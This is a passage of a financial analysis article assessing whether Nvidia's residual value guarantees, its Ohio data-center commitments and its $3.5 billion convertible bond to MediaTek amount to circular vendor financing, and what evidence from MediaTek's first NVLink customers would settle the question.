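A residual value guarantee is a promise that equipment will be worth at least a certain amount at a later date. Suppose a lender finances $10 billion of computers and Nvidia guarantees that they will be worth at least $4 billion in five years. If they are worth only $1 billion by then, Nvidia pays $3 billion. Nvidia pays nothing at the start, but the computers are most likely to lose value when demand for its new ones is also weak.

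Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest*, pointed out that Nvidia's $105 billion of guarantees would end if the counterparty obtained a credit rating, so Nvidia would stay exposed unless that company became strong enough to borrow on its own.

Nvidia's plan to support OpenAI's Ohio project shrank from $250 billion to $120 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026). In August, Nvidia also announced a financing platform with several financial institutions that aims to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, the Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported.

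These commitments resemble Lucent's much more than the MediaTek bond does. Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was, but $118 billion is still almost two quarters of its profit.

### The critics and Nvidia's defense

James Kisner of Water Tower Research, an equity research firm, told Osmonbekov in November that Nvidia is "double exposed". If AI spending fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its investments would lose value. Kisner said a real cynic could accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand, but added that it has the cash to invest and the stock market has rewarded it for doing so. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, compared Nvidia's vendor financing to a Jenga tower.

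Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent in a memo to analysts in November 2025, saying it did not rely on vendor financing to grow its revenue. That claim was easier to accept then, because Nvidia had spent only $4.95 billion on other companies' stock in the first nine months of that financial year and had not yet guaranteed the Ohio project.

Kress offered a different defense on the earnings call of 17 November 2026. She said that Nvidia's suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need capital to do it, and that helping them was a very good use of Nvidia's money. She also said Nvidia would look closely at a customer's strength and plans before helping to finance its data center. The argument about suppliers applies well to MediaTek, which builds half of the GB10 chip and has to pay for parts months before its customers pay for finished accelerators. It is a weaker reason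 to guarantee a customer's data center, where creditworthy borrowers are scarce.

Some of the demand for Nvidia's chips does not depend on Nvidia's investments. Amazon, for example, pays for its GPUs out of a large and profitable business, and Nvidia has not had to buy shares in it to get the orders. It is unclear how much of the growth comes from companies that could not order on the same scale without help, and Nvidia's published revenue figures do not list sales to those companies separately.

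Cash flow provides a partial check. Nvidia counts a sale as revenue when it delivers the product, even if the customer pays later. In the July quarter, its operations produced $24.1 billion of cash, about half as much as in the previous quarter, according to Securities Times, while its net profit was $59.7 billion. The amount customers owed rose from $40.7 billion to $63.1 billion over the same three months. This pattern can have harmless causes, such as large shipments near the end of a quarter, tax payments and purchases of parts. It would be more worrying if unpaid bills kept growing faster than sales for several quarters.

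### Who pays whom in the MediaTek deal

Nvidia lends MediaTek $3.5 billion through the bond. MediaTek must repay it in 2031 unless Nvidia takes shares instead. Nvidia presumably also pays MediaTek for the PC chips, because MediaTek supplies part of each one.

Payments for an NVLink XPU start with an outside customer, either a cloud company or an AI developer, that orders the chip and pays MediaTek. MediaTek pays TSMC and the other manufacturers, and either MediaTek or the customer pays Nvidia for the Fusion chiplets. The customer or its server maker also buys the NVLink switches. Nvidia's loan can help MediaTek pay for parts before the customer pays, but MediaTek still needs an outside customer to order the chip.

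The amounts make circular financing even less likely. If a chiplet costs $2,000, MediaTek would have to buy 1.75 million of them to send $3.5 billion back to Nvidia, and it would expect its customers to reimburse it for all of them. The deal also can't explain Nvidia's sales in 2026 or 2027, because any XPU it brings in will arrive later. Even if MediaTek had spent the whole $3.5 billion on Nvidia products in the October quarter, that would have been only 3 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

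The Securities Times summary of MediaTek's stock-exchange filing mentions no requirement that MediaTek spend the money on Nvidia's products. Taiwanese companies often state that the purpose of an overseas bond is to buy materials in foreign currencies. Such wording would allow MediaTek to buy chiplets with the proceeds but would not require it to.

Some of the money may be helping one of Nvidia's competitors. If KGI is right that MediaTek will spend the bond proceeds mainly on supplies, Nvidia is probably helping to finance the production of Google's TPUs, which cloud customers can rent instead of Nvidia's GPUs. The proceeds can't be traced to particular purchases, though, because they are mixed with the rest of MediaTek's cash.

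The strongest reason to call the MediaTek investment circular financing is that the same downturn could hurt both Nvidia's sales and its investment. If demand for AI chips collapsed, Nvidia would sell fewer GPUs, and its right to convert the bond into shares would lose most of its value. But MediaTek would still owe Nvidia the $3.5 billion, whereas Nvidia's shares in CoreWeave could become worthless.

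### Favoring NVLink over its rivals

A stronger objection to the MediaTek investment is that it could steer customers towards NVLink, even if they all pay with their own money. Chai Daixuan, a managing director at the consultancy CIC, told Securities Times that backing MediaTek and Marvell helps Nvidia counter Broadcom's dominance in custom chips for cloud companies. Chai also sees NVLink Fusion as a way to compete with the Ethernet technology Broadcom supports.

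MediaTek has reasons to favor Nvidia when it advises customers, since Nvidia is now its lender, its partner in PC chips and a possible source of further investment. MediaTek also has a limited number of engineers, and those learning to integrate the Fusion chiplet are unavailable to prepare a UALink or Ethernet version. The NVLink design might then be ready sooner simply because MediaTek put more people on it.

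The bond doesn't directly reward MediaTek for steering customers toward NVLink, because MediaTek owes Nvidia the same amount whichever network they choose. If a customer wants Ethernet, MediaTek would lose a profitable order by refusing. Eight months after Nvidia invested in it, Marvell decided to replace its UALink switches with Ethernet ones, which also suggests that an investment from Nvidia doesn't make a company do what Nvidia wants.

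Rivals might still struggle to match Nvidia's offer. A young company selling UALink switches can't lend a design partner $3.5 billion at no interest. Broadcom could afford to, but it competes with MediaTek for the same customers. This advantage comes from Nvidia's wealth and would exist even if none of its sales were circular.

### What would change the assessment

Whether the investment is circular financing depends most on who MediaTek's first NVLink customer is. If it is OpenAI or Anthropic, some of Nvidia's money could pass through the AI developer to MediaTek and back to Nvidia as payment for chiplets and switches. The charge of circular financing would then have some merit, though the customer's other investors and its own revenue would probably cover most of the order. The charge would be stronger still if Nvidia provided a guarantee for the data center that housed the XPUs. An order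 from a large cloud company, paid for out of its existing profits, would weaken the charge.

A private promise by MediaTek to buy a minimum number of chiplets could also matter, because MediaTek might then have to take them before it had customers for them, as Winstar did with Lucent's equipment. Neither company has announced such a promise. A discount on chiplets for each customer that MediaTek moved away from Ethernet would be evidence of steering, but not of circular sales.

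Nvidia may now be less willing to keep investing. The company announced in November that Huang had resigned as chief executive and from the board, and Kisner expects Kress to continue the strategy with "a little more conservatism". If MediaTek's NVLink business carried on without further money from Nvidia, that would suggest customers wanted the product.

MediaTek's annual reports should eventually provide firmer evidence. In their annual reports, Taiwanese companies have to list any supplier that accounts for at least 10% of their purchases, though sometimes under a code name. Nvidia may never reach that threshold, since its chiplets would be a small part of the cost of each XPU. If a new supplier of that size appeared before MediaTek had an NVLink chip in production, investors would have reason to ask what MediaTek was buying from it.
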